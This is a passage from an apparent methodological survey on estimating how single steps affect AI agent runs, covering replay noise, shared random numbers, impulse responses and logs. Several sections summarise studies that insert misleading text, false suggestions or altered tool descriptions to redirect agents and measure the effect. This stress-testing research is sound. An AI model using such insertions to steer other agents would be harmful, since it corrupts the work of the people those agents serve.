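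Larger effects take far fewer continuations to detect. The decision in the refund run raised the chance of a bad end from 0.34 to 0.90, and detecting an effect that large would take only about eight continuations per arm, although the formula is rough at such small numbers. Halving the effect size roughly quadruples the number of continuations needed.

The same problem arises when the outcome is a continuous score. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 identical runs for each of six combinations of agent and model. The standard deviation between identical runs was typically 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. In comparisons using three runs of each combination, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the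 time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

The best use of a fixed budget depends on the question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from drawing a new answer to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If a researcher wants a step's contribution to one particular run, only the first kind matters, and more continuations reduce it. For the average effect of a kind of step, such as checking the refund policy, the runs themselves are also a sample. With $n$ runs and $K$ pairs of continuations in each, the squared standard error is

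$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effect between runs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the difference within one pair. Suppose $\tau=0.2$, $\sigma^2=0.5$ and the budget allows 400 pairs. Sixteen pairs in each of 25 runs give a standard error of 0.053, and one pair in each of 400 runs gives 0.037. The second design says almost nothing about any single run, but it gives the better average.

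### Matteson's three passes

Nils Matteson's *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* measures how far numerical noise alone can disturb estimates of this kind. The experiment examines single tokens in a model's solutions to school mathematics problems, written without tools. It uses tokens where the model's two leading candidates had similar probabilities, the larger less than about 2.7 times the smaller. The model finishes the solution $K$ times from the token it chose and $K$ times from the alternative, which is forced. The token's estimated effect is the difference in the share of correct answers between the two sets.

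Most studies restart the model by feeding it the text up to that point. But while a model writes, the server stores intermediate results for every token, and recomputing them from the text can change the order of addition. Matteson therefore measured every effect three times:

1. In the first pass, the model resumed from the stored results of the original solution.
2. The second pass sent exactly the same requests again. Its disagreement with the first is the noise floor, meaning how often two nominally identical measurements differ.
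3. Before the third pass, Matteson cleared the stored results, so the server had to recompute them from the text.

All three used the same random seeds, so the sampler should have picked the same tokens unless the probabilities had changed.

The table shows how often the sign of an estimate (positive, zero or negative) differed from the first pass, excluding tokens where all passes gave zero. The last two columns cover tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction, which a researcher might select as "critical". Overlap is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

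| Model and continuations per arm | Sign differs after re-feeding | Sign differs after repeating | Overlap after re-feeding | Overlap after repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | 33.8% | 15.1% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 35.7% | 10.4% | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | 36.8% | 23.0% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 at temperature zero | 40.2% | 13.8% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 7B trained with reinforcement learning, 4 | 35.4% | 9.1% | 0.66 | 0.88 |
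| Phi-4-mini, 4 | 48.6% | 20.8% | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with batch-invariant kernels, 4 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Re-feeding thus added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement to the noise floor. This count is biased slightly upward, because the re-feeding pass can bring in tokens that had no effect in the first pass. Among tokens with a nonzero effect in the first pass, re-feeding added 7 to 21 points.

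Most of the changes were small. With four continuations per arm, a single different answer can move an estimate from 0 to 0.25. Only 0.5% to 6.2% of tokens switched between helpful and harmful after re-feeding, compared with 0% to 5.9% after simple repetition. In the main configuration, re-feeding shifted the average effect by −0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.006, so the errors are consistent with a mean of zero.

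The test with batch-invariant kernels is the most convincing part of the study. All three passes agreed on every one of 395 tokens. This suggests that numerical differences were the cause and that a fault in the experiment's software is unlikely. However, Matteson ran this test in only one configuration, and the whole study used one kind of problem, one serving program and one type of graphics processor. Matteson also didn't run a second re-feeding pass, so the noise within re-feeding is unknown. Matteson develops a tool for saving a model's internal state and so has an interest in the result, but the study's first recommendation is to use batch-invariant kernels, which others developed. The study cost less than $10 in computing, so others can repeat it cheaply.

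### Why averages survive and selections do not

Averaging reduces this noise because positive and negative errors partly cancel. If $n$ estimates have independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of their average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

Random variation affects the selection of individual steps more than it affects an average over many steps, because each selection depends on one noisy estimate. Suppose a researcher lists every step with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, and many steps have a true effect of exactly 0.5. Each of these steps has about a half chance of being listed. If the experiment is run twice, about a quarter of them will be on both lists and three quarters on at least one, so only a third of those listed at all will be listed both times. Their average estimated effect would hardly change between the two runs. In Matteson's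 data, whenever two passes disagreed about whether to select a step, at least one of the two estimates was no further from the threshold than a single answer could move it.

For errors to cancel, they must also have no systematic direction. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses replays to train coding agents, deliberately replaced some replayed outputs with outputs from other reruns. Averaging two alternative continuations instead of using one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of the trained agent's success rate. According to the paper, averaging generally can't remove a systematic shift, such as one that an incomplete snapshot might cause.

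The largest estimated effect in a run is usually an overestimate. If a run had 50 steps, none with any effect, then with 16 continuations per arm and a success rate near one half, each estimate would have a standard error of about 0.18. The largest of 50 independent standard normal errors averages about 2.25, so the most harmful-looking step would appear to lower the success rate by about $2.25\times0.18\approx0.40$. The ordinary 95% interval around that estimate doesn't correct for this, because it doesn't account for the step having been selected as the most extreme of 50.

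Canale and Soulis report results that illustrate both points. They asked one model, GPT-6 Luna, to diagnose the same 62 failed runs twice. Its average gain over the placebo was 37.1 percentage points the first time and 33.5 the second, but its scores on individual runs differed by 21 points on average. Part of that difference arose because the model chose a different step on about a quarter of the runs, and part is noise from using only five continuations per arm.

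Canale and Soulis also tried to collect repeatable failures from a stronger agent that passed 92% of its tasks. From 210 first attempts, they kept each failure where the agent failed again on at least one of two further tries. Three runs qualified, but when the agent continued from an early point in those runs with nothing changed, it succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time. If every attempt had failed independently with probability 0.08, between two and three runs would be expected to qualify by chance. They had a second check in place and discarded all three runs.

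### Using the same random numbers in both arms

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.5 after one step and 0.6 after an alternative step, and a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 decides each continuation. The continuation from the first step succeeds if $u<0.5$, and the one from the second succeeds if $u<0.6$. When the two continuations use separate random numbers, their outcomes often differ by chance. Using the same number for both continuations in a pair means their outcomes differ only when $u$ falls between 0.5 and 0.6, so every difference is due to the step. Detecting the effect then takes about 70 pairs instead of 385.

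Statisticians call this technique common random numbers. With $K$ pairs, the variance of the estimated effect is

$$\frac{s_1^2+s_0^2-2\,r\,s_1s_0}{K},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations of the outcome in the two arms and $r$ is the correlation within pairs. Independent draws give $r=0$. In the example, sharing $u$ gives $r\approx0.82$. If $r$ were negative, sharing would make the estimate worse.

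A language model needs many random numbers, one set for each token. The Gumbel-max method makes them reusable. For each candidate token $i$ with probability $p_i$, the sampler draws a number $g_i$ from a fixed bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the largest value of

$$\log p_i+g_i.$$

The sampler then picks each token with exactly its probability $p_i$. Say the candidates are "refund" with probability 0.6 and "ask" with 0.4, and the noise values are 0.3 and 0.5. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.21 and −0.42, so the sampler picks "refund". If a different history changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the same noise gives −0.06 and −0.70, and the sampler still picks "refund". With 0.4 and 0.6, the totals are −0.62 and −0.01, and it picks "ask". In general, the choice can change only if the chosen token's probability falls relative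 to another token's.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, implement this by saving the state of the random-number generator at each token, which takes little memory. The saved state is needed when the continuation begins in the middle of a text, because restarting with the original seed would give the first new token the noise used for the first token of the original.

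Shared noise saves more samples when the two arms are more similar. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare different models on the same questions. This reduced the number of samples needed by 40% for two Llama models of different sizes and by up to 75% for very similar models. For very different models, the correlation was close to zero and shared noise saved almost no samples.

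Two continuations of an agent's run may start out similar and then diverge. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence, and had the model write the rest again with the same random noise. The next sentence was identical and the one after it began the same way, but Lyra ended up alone, while Maeve was reunited with a lost love. The noise is matched by position in the text, so once the texts differ, the random number used to pick a verb in one may be used to pick a comma in the other. An agent's continuations also receive different tool results and may take different numbers of steps.

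Rounding noise weakens the coupling further. In Matteson's experiment, identical requests with identical seeds still gave different results for 9% to 23% of the counted estimates on an ordinary server. Shared noise therefore probably helps most with small changes, short horizons and batch-invariant kernels. Nobody seems to have measured how much it helps over dozens of agent steps.

Random numbers are easier to share across copies in a simulated environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the position in the random sequence that decided which tool calls failed, which gave all the copies common random numbers. But an extra call in one arm would still shift the numbers for every later call in that arm. A simulator could avoid this by tying each number to a particular call instead of drawing the numbers in order.

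### What would have happened in this very run

Common random numbers affect only the precision of an average effect, but they change the estimate itself when we measure how often the step would have changed the outcome.

Suppose the two arms have success rates of 0.5 and 0.6. If the runs in each pair share a random number $u$, their outcomes differ in 10% of pairs, always in favour of the second arm. If they use separate numbers, their outcomes differ in 50% of pairs, with the second arm doing better in 30% and the first in 20%. The average effect is 0.1 in both cases, but the share of runs in which the step appears to change the result depends on the pairing as well as the agent.

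*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to distinguish interventions from counterfactuals. An intervention shows what tends to happen after a change, while a counterfactual concerns what would have happened on one past occasion with the same random draws. Two sampling mechanisms can produce the same distribution of outcomes under every possible intervention and still give different counterfactuals.

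Suppose an agent refunds with probability one half whether the customer's message is polite or rude. One sampler draws $u$ uniformly from 0 to 1 and refunds when $u<0.5$ for either tone, so changing the tone with $u$ fixed never changes the decision. Another refunds when $u<0.5$ after a polite message and when $u\ge0.5$ after a rude one, so the same change always reverses the decision. Both samplers produce the same success rates, so those rates can't be used to tell which one the agent uses.

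The sampler is software, so its mechanism is a matter of fact for a researcher who runs the model and has saved the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues also show how to draw noise values consistent with a text already written, assuming the Gumbel mechanism. But an investigator using a hosted model usually knows neither the mechanism nor the noise. Even a correct answer would depend partly on a programmer's choice between samplers that behave identically on average, which seems a poor basis for assigning blame.

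The step effect averages over everything that could follow, so we don't have to assume anything about the noise to say that the decision raised the chance of a loss from 0.34 to 0.90. We do need such an assumption to say that this customer's refund would not have gone out without that decision.

### Controls, repeats and fresh data

Every replay experiment needs an arm in which nothing changes, such as the placebo that Canale and Soulis use. When they applied it at random steps of their failed runs and continued from there, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Comparing these continuations with a second set of placebo continuations gave an effect of −0.6 points, close to the true value of zero.

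When the outcome is which action the agent takes, the control has to measure how often identical calls lead to different actions. *ReplayLens* (2026) makes two fresh calls in each condition and subtracts the disagreement within conditions from the disagreement between them. If the action differs in 30% of comparisons between conditions and 20% of comparisons between identical calls, the change accounts for 10 percentage points. Repeating the control also shows the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) therefore treats a measured effect of zero as "indistinguishable" at the number of samples drawn, not as proof that the step had no effect.

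To avoid exaggerating the largest effect, a researcher can choose a step using one set of continuations and estimate its effect using a new set on both sides of the step. In the example of 50 steps that do nothing, the largest effect in the first set is about 0.40, but the new set gives an average of zero for the chosen step. Adding new continuations to the old ones removes only part of the exaggeration. If a researcher selects a step from 8 continuations per arm, draws 24 more per arm and averages all 32, a quarter of the original exaggeration remains.

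Splitting the work this way also saves computation. Screening 50 steps with 16 continuations each takes 800 continuations, and testing the five most suspicious steps with 390 new continuations on each side takes at most 3,900 more. The total is less than a quarter of the 20,000 needed to test every step equally well. However, a step with a true effect of 10 points would be among the five only about a quarter of the time. Screening therefore works well for finding steps that ruin a run, but badly when a run fails through many small losses.

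## How does the effect vary with size, context and time?

Even a precise estimate of a step's effect holds only for the shock, history and horizon used to measure it. Gouriéroux and Lee (2025), in *Identification of Impulse Response Functions for Nonlinear Dynamic Models*, write the response as a function of the horizon, the size of the shock, the history, and every later shock. One measured curve would cover every case in a linear model, but it can't for an agent, because agents aren't linear.

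### What changes without linearity

Suppose an agent sets a time limit in a configuration file, and the damage one step later is the square of its error:

$$y_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t^2.$$

If the errors average zero and have a variance of 1, the damage expected before the step is 1. Once the agent makes an error of size $e$, the damage is $e^2$, so the response is $e^2-1$.

| Error $e$ | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
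|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in expected damage | 3 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

Doubling the error from 1 to 2 raises the response from 0 to 3. Errors of 2 and −2 both do harm, so they don't cancel. Even an error of zero has an effect, because the agent could have got the limit wrong. If $k$ programs read the file and the damage is $k\varepsilon_t^2$, the effect also depends on the history, since the same error does no damage when $k=0$.

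*Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions* (Potter, 1998) derives the same dependence on size, sign and history for a much broader class of models. It also gives an economic example of the zero-size shock. When dividends follow a nonlinear process, a stock's expected value can change even on a day when the dividend is exactly as expected.

### The generalized impulse response

The standard definition for nonlinear systems comes from Koop, Pesaran and Potter (1996), in *Impulse response analysis in nonlinear multivariate models*. For a shock of size $e$ that arrives after a particular history $\omega$, the generalized impulse response at horizon $h$ is

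$$GI(h,e,\omega)=E[Y_{t+h}\mid \varepsilon_t=e,\;h_t=\omega]-E[Y_{t+h}\mid h_t=\omega].$$

Both terms average over everything that may happen after the shock. The second also averages over the shock itself, so the baseline is the outcome expected before the shock arrived, rather than the outcome expected after a shock of zero.

The response curve $\delta_t(h)$ from re-running an agent is this formula applied to one recorded run. The history $\omega$ is everything that preceded step $t$, and $e$ stands for the random draws that produced the recorded response and tool result.

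Potter compares four definitions of an impulse response that give the same information in a linear model but different information in a nonlinear one. Each has a rough counterpart for agents.

| Potter's definition | Counterpart for an agent | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two paths with the same later shocks | Two continuations with common random numbers | The answer depends on which later draws occur |
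| Change in the expected outcome when the latest value moves by a chosen amount | A forced action against the original one | The researcher has to choose the alternative |
| Rate of change for a tiny shock | None, since no tiny change turns one action into another | Real shocks are often large |
| Change in the expected outcome once the latest value is known | The step effect | The answer depends on how likely the alternatives were |

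Potter prefers the last definition, which needs no artificial shock and averages zero over the shocks that could have occurred. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller reject setting all later shocks to zero as unrealistic. With those shocks set to zero, a small change in a parameter of a nonlinear equation can also turn a path that settles down into a chaotic one. Borovicka and colleagues use the third definition. Their responses to small changes do scale with the size of the change, but they say these responses only hint at the effects of large changes and can't replace a full calculation.

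Gouriéroux and Lee address the problem of units by defining the size of a shock by its place in the distribution of possible shocks, so that a large shock is one that rarely occurs. For an agent, this would mean measuring the size of a step by how improbable it was. Researchers have so far mostly used cruder measures, such as the number of tokens they inserted.

Gouriéroux and Lee also warn that the shocks in a nonlinear model depend on the length of a period. Merging two periods produces a new shock that generally depends on the starting point as well as on the two old shocks. If one researcher treats reasoning and action as a single step and another treats them as two, their step effects still add up to the same total, but a "typical shock" in one analysis has no simple equivalent in the other.

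### An average that describes no run

Suppose a tool returns a false result. In 10% of runs the agent doesn't check it, and the agent's chance of success falls by 80 percentage points. In the other 90% the agent checks it, and its chance of success doesn't change. The average loss is $0.1\times80=8$ points, although the loss in any one run is either 80 points or zero.

The agents that fail to check may already differ before the false result arrives, for instance because their instructions don't mention checking. The generalized response is then a loss of 80 points for one history in ten and zero for the rest. Alternatively, every agent may be equally likely to check, and one in ten happens not to. The response is then a loss of 8 points for every history, and the 80 and the zero are only the losses in individual continuations.

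An average over whole runs can't show whether a false result causes a huge loss in a few runs or the same small loss in all of them. To find out, a researcher can restore many different runs to the moment of the false result and sample several continuations from each. If only a few runs show a huge loss, a developer could fix them by changing their instructions.

Economists also distinguish these quantities. *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors* (2025) computes a conditional response for each history, then averages over the observed histories to get an unconditional one, which corresponds to the 8 points. *A fully nonlinear structural vector autoregressive model identified via independent innovation analysis* (2026) pairs each history with the shock that actually followed it. This keeps the simulated combinations realistic, which is also the purpose of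 keeping a change to an agent's step on-policy. Differences between histories can matter. *Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions and Local Projections* (2023) quotes Koop and colleagues' observation that a shock in a recession doesn't persist in the same way as one in an expansion.

A shock can also move the system from one kind of history to another. *Impulse Response Functions for Self-Exciting Nonlinear Models* (Francis, Owyang and Soques, 2023) studies economies in which this happens. An agent that catches a false result may check every later one, so computing its response as if it remained careless would be a mistake.

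The effects of changing an agent's input can be uneven. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested real agents on 50 office and software tasks, altering one input at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the context inherited from earlier work, or the description of the tools. On average, ten models lost 21.8% of their score on one set of tasks and 26.4% on the other. For one of the models, Hunyuan-3-High, the alterations raised the mean token count of a successful run by 73% but barely changed the median, because most successful runs used about as many tokens as before and a few used far more.

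### How much text it takes to redirect a loop

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) varied the size of the shock. The model, gpt-4o-mini, received a short opening text and continued it for 30 steps, reading its own earlier output each time. It had no tools and no task. At a fixed step, Kaplanski inserted a passage from late in another run of the same kind, so that it might seem to belong. Each altered run was matched with two unaltered runs that had the same opening.

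To compare endings, Kaplanski converted the last 4,000 characters of each run into a list of numbers representing their content and sorted the results into 12 clusters. The unaltered twins ended in different clusters 35% of the time, which is the noise floor. With about 40 inserted tokens, an altered run and its twin ended in different clusters half of the time, and the rate levelled off near 67% at 400 tokens. Subtracting the noise floor leaves an effect of about 15 percentage points at 40 tokens and at most about 32 at 400, so ten times as much text had only about twice the effect. Off-topic text of the same lengths had no clear effect.

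Kaplanski's measure of lasting departure counts a run only if it changed cluster right after the insertion and was still outside its original cluster at the end, because ending in a different cluster doesn't by itself show that the insertion moved the run and kept it there.

| Memory rule | Inserted tokens | Lasting departure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last 12,000 characters | 400 | about 36% |
| Keep everything | 400 | about 50% |
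| Keep everything | 1,500 | 75–80% |

Comparing the first and last rows would exaggerate the influence of memory, because the amount of inserted text also differs. At 400 tokens, keeping everything in memory adds about 14 points, and the rest of the increase comes from inserting more text. Kaplanski also doesn't subtract a noise floor from these rates, although a run can drift out of its original cluster even when nothing is inserted.

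The memory rule matters because text can influence a step directly only while it is in the model's context. With the 12,000-character limit, the insertion dropped out after 10 to 15 steps. After that, it could affect later steps only through what the model had written under its influence. One would expect the effect to hold up for those 10 to 15 steps and then weaken. With full memory, the insertion can act directly until the end.

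A third rule keeps only the latest output. An insertion that replaces that output becomes the model's entire memory, so the loop almost always switches, but this is weak evidence about the model. When Kaplanski instead showed the model the insertion once and kept the model's own reply as its memory, the switching rate was only 12% to 32%. Replacing an agent's history with a summary is similar to this third rule. If the summary contains an error, the agent no longer sees the original evidence alongside it.

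Shortening an agent's history can make it less reliable, because this removes facts the agent needs as well as errors. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models artificial tasks such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions. Each time the number of operations doubled, the odds of success fell by about a third with the full history and by about half with a shortened one.

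Kaplanski's stricter measure counts a run only if it ends in the same cluster it entered right after the insertion. With full memory, 51% of runs met this condition for insertions of 1,500 tokens, 32% for 2,000 and 41% for 3,000, so larger insertions appeared to have a smaller lasting effect. When Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps, the figures became 53%, 46% and 46%, and the remaining dip could easily be chance. Part of the original dip arose because the first measurement mostly captured the inserted text, while the last captured text the model had written. The choice of outcome and horizon can therefore make the effect of size look nonlinear.

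None of these outcomes measures task success. A coding agent that fixes a bug in a different file might change cluster and still do its job, while one wrong digit in a bank account number could ruin a payment without changing the cluster. Kaplanski states that runs in similar clusters need not be correct.

### Small edits and repeated ones

The amount of text changed can be a misleading measure of an edit's size. Xu and colleagues studied 67 edits to the tools available to Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points and adding a fake one by 4.3. They argue that a false description produces no error message, whereas an agent can notice a missing tool and work around it. This fits Kraishan's finding that agents notice explicit errors more often than plausible wrong values. But the groups are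 small. Descriptions and removals had 19 edits each, so their drops correspond to net losses of four successes and one, respectively.

Repeating a shock is another way to make it larger. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciARP, a benchmark that inserts false or misleading material into scientific problems that an agent solves over several turns. The table shows how far accuracy fell after one or three insertions of the same kind of material.

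| Inserted material | Once | Three times |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that contradicts earlier results | 59.2 points | 76.2 points |
| A suggestion to use the wrong method | 44.8 points | 72.5 points |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 87.7 points | 90.1 points |

Tripling the shock never tripled the loss of accuracy, and couldn't have, because accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points. Any outcome measured as a success rate has this limit, so a shock may seem weak only because the agent was already likely to fail.

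### How settled the agent already is

An agent's reaction to a suggestion depends on how strongly it already favours something else. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, 2026) measured this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model that had to fetch a key and unlock a door in a small maze drawn in text. The model wrote its reasoning before each move. The researchers cut the reasoning off at various points, made the model choose immediately among the four directions, and recorded the probability of each.

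They then added a sentence stating that the model's current second choice was correct. The table covers the 201 cases in which that choice differed from the move the model eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Cases in which the model switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

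A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases, so most of these switches were due to the suggestion.

A push of constant strength could produce a pattern like this. Suppose the suggestion always multiplies the odds of the alternative by 7. If the model's first choice is initially twice as likely as the alternative, the push raises the alternative's probability from 33% to 78%, making it the more likely choice. If the first choice is initially 24 times as likely, the same push raises the alternative's probability from 4% to 23%, and the first choice remains more likely.

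The model's preference typically stabilized about halfway through its reasoning, so it was usually more settled by the time a later sentence was inserted. Some of the pattern could therefore be due to position. When Okcu and colleagues adjusted for position, the correlation between confidence and switching weakened from −0.42 to −0.18.

The experiment measures only the immediate response, because the model must choose right after the insertion. This gives it no chance to return to its original preference, which models often did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The experiment also doesn't show whether a changed move made the agent less likely to reach the goal, since a detour in a maze may add only a couple of steps.

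### Effects that arrive late

Some shocks have no visible effect until the agent uses the affected information. If an agent accepts a misattributed citation on turn 2 and first relies on it on turn 5, anyone who checks on turn 3 will find no effect.

SciARP measures this delay in the most detail. Lyu and colleagues turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics into tasks of 3 to 13 turns and tested eight models. They ran a clean and an altered version of each task, then looked for the first turn on which the altered run had incorrect information, used invalid reasoning or failed to make progress, and the clean run did not.

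For altered citations, 74% of failures appeared only after at least two further turns, compared with 58% for altered data. Most failures began immediately when the alteration replaced a scientific term with an equivalent one (94%), introduced a false causal claim (84%) or introduced a contradictory statement (82%).

The clean and altered runs were sampled independently, so some differences between them must be due to chance. A random slip three turns after the alteration would look like a delayed effect, and Lyu and colleagues don't report these timings for a pair of clean runs. However, the change to equivalent terms lowered the models' accuracy by only a few points, so random slips should make up a large share of its apparent failures and spread them over many turns. Since nearly all of them began immediately, chance probably doesn't explain most of the delay for citations and data.

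Coding agents show a similar lag. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites 1,794 annotated coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

Some models of influence can't represent delayed effects. *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) assumes that the influence of one response on another is $\beta^{\,j-i}$, where $j-i$ is the number of steps between them and $\beta$ is a decay rate. This assumption makes it possible to prove limits on how far errors accumulate, but when $\beta$ is below 1, the influence is always greatest at the next step. The model therefore can't describe a citation error whose effects appear only after three turns.

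The step value can change before a symptom appears. If a wrong citation is sure to spoil the answer eventually, the chance of success falls as soon as the agent accepts it. The same thing happened in the Matplotlib run that Shen and colleagues measured. Only intermediate measurements, such as the number of incorrect facts in the current turn, show the delay.

The effect of a shock also depends on when it arrives. In SciARP, moving the wrong-method suggestion from early to late in the task increased the loss of accuracy from 30.6 to 37.3 points, and moving a change of units increased it from 3.7 to 10.9 points. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a late change leaves the agent less opportunity to check and correct it. The pattern appeared for several of the alterations that could be placed early or late, which doesn't establish that early errors are less dangerous in general.

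### Do agents correct their errors?

An error is absorbing if an agent that makes it never gets back on course. A simple calculation shows that a response curve can fade even when errors are absorbing.

Let $a$ be the chance that a correct run goes wrong at any step and $c$ the chance that a run in error corrects itself. If $p_h$ is the probability of being in error after $h$ steps, then

$$p_{h+1}=(1-c)\,p_h+a\,(1-p_h).$$

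Now start one run with an error and another without. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference between their probabilities shrinks by a factor of $1-a-c$ at each step, so the response at horizon $h$ is

$$(1-a-c)^h.$$

With $a=0$ and $c=0.05$, agents correct 5% of errors at each step, and the response falls to 0.36 after 20 steps. With $a=0.05$ and $c=0$, agents never correct an error, but the response still falls to 0.36 because 64% of the runs that started without an error have since made one. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to look at the two arms separately. The share of initially wrong runs that are still wrong falls to 36% in the first case and stays at 100% in the second.

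Mittal argues that errors are absorbing, because agents in long runs rarely recovered after a first error. The share of correct steps in these runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal takes this decline as a sign that the risk of error grows during a run, but absorbing errors would make accuracy fall even if the risk stayed constant, because more and more runs would already have gone wrong.

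Mittal's tasks also make recovery unusually hard. In one, the agent applies a series of edits to a short string, so one wrong edit makes every later result wrong unless the agent goes back and redoes it. Most of the models were old or small by late 2026. The paper's projections to other benchmarks are also unreliable. With Mittal's average reliability of 0.61 per step, the stated formula gives a success rate of $0.61^8\approx0.02$ for eight steps, but the paper reports 0.42.

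Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed on an altered task after succeeding on the clean version. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In 13, its first visible mistake was to accept a corrupted value and carry it into its later work. These runs show how an uncorrected error spreads, but they can't show how often agents recover, because the researchers selected only failures. Each version also ran only once, so some of these agents might have failed the clean task on a second attempt.

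In SciARP, 17.1% of the effects that lasted beyond the turn on which they first appeared later disappeared, and 82.9% were still present on the final turn. This is stronger evidence for persistence than Mittal's because the tasks are more varied and the models more recent. However, the figures leave out effects confined to a single turn, such as an error that the agent corrected on the next turn, so the overall rate of correction could be higher than 17.1%.

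Agents sometimes recover from errors. In an example from *When to Intervene?* (2026), an agent searching for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3. It typed "SEA" there at step 4, recognized the problem at step 5, and reopened the airline's page at step 8. The error was gone after five steps, but the agent could no longer use those steps for the rest of the task. The paper therefore counts recovering from an error separately from completing the task.

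The right way to recover also depends on the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* says that an agent should wait out a dropped connection, correct an empty field before calling again, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission. Repeating a call can therefore be a sensible recovery from one error but a continuation of another. An agent's failure to recover also doesn't prove that recovery was impossible. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses "unrecoverable" to mean only that no recovery was observed.

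Replays can test the effect of a correction by starting runs with and without it from the same point. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) leaves the environment unchanged but shows the agent outdated information or none at all. After a set number of actions, the agent either receives the current information or continues without it. Comparing the two runs shows whether the correction rescued the run or made it worse, and varying the delay shows how long the error remains correctable.

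## Can the response be estimated from logs alone?

Re-running an agent from every step is expensive, and it isn't safe when the run includes real payments. But logs are plentiful. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) gathered 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks that publish full logs.

A log contains only one continuation from each history, so it can't show how much one step contributed to a particular run. It may still show a step's average effect over many runs.

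### One regression for each horizon

Suppose a researcher wants to know how checking the refund policy affects a support agent's later steps. The local projection, which Òscar Jordà introduced in 2005, is the regression

$$Y_{i,t+h}=a_h+b_hX_{it}+c_hW_{it}+e_{i,t+h}.$$

$Y_{i,t+h}$ is the later outcome in run $i$, such as whether a wrong refund has gone out by step $t+h$. $X_{it}$ is 1 if the agent checked the policy at step $t$ and 0 if it didn't. $W_{it}$ contains control variables, which are facts from before the step, such as task difficulty or the number of earlier tool errors. $c_h$ measures how well these variables predict the outcome. The constant $a_h$ sets the baseline, and the error $e_{i,t+h}$ is everything else. The coefficients $b_0, b_1, b_2,\dots$ from the separate regressions form the estimated response curve.

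Montiel Olea and colleagues point out that $b_h$ would be the same if the researcher first predicted $X$ from the controls and then used only the part left unpredicted. The choice of controls therefore determines what counts as the shock. If the agent tends to check the policy when a customer is angry, and $W$ doesn't include the customer's mood, then $b_h$ includes part of the effect of anger.

A vector autoregression takes a different route to the same curve. It predicts only one step ahead, then applies the same rule repeatedly to reach longer horizons. Montiel Olea and colleagues compare the two methods on a series in which a shock has a small extra effect one period later:

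$$y_t=0.85\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t+0.1\,\varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

The true response is 0.95 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.50 after five. With a lot of data, an autoregression that uses only the previous value estimates that 87% carries over each period, so its estimated responses are 0.87, 0.76 and 0.51, which are too low at first and then slightly too high. A local projection estimates the response at each horizon directly and avoids most of this bias, but its estimates vary more from sample to sample.

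The extra precision of the autoregression can be misleading. In another of their examples, there are 100 observations, the autoregression's standard error is 0.4 times that of the local projection, and the effects it leaves out account for only 1% of the variance of its errors. Its bias can still be as large as

$$\sqrt{100\times0.01}\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{0.4^2}-1}\approx2.3$$

standard errors, so an ordinary 95% interval could easily miss the truth. Adding more lags removes the bias, but it also removes the gain in precision.

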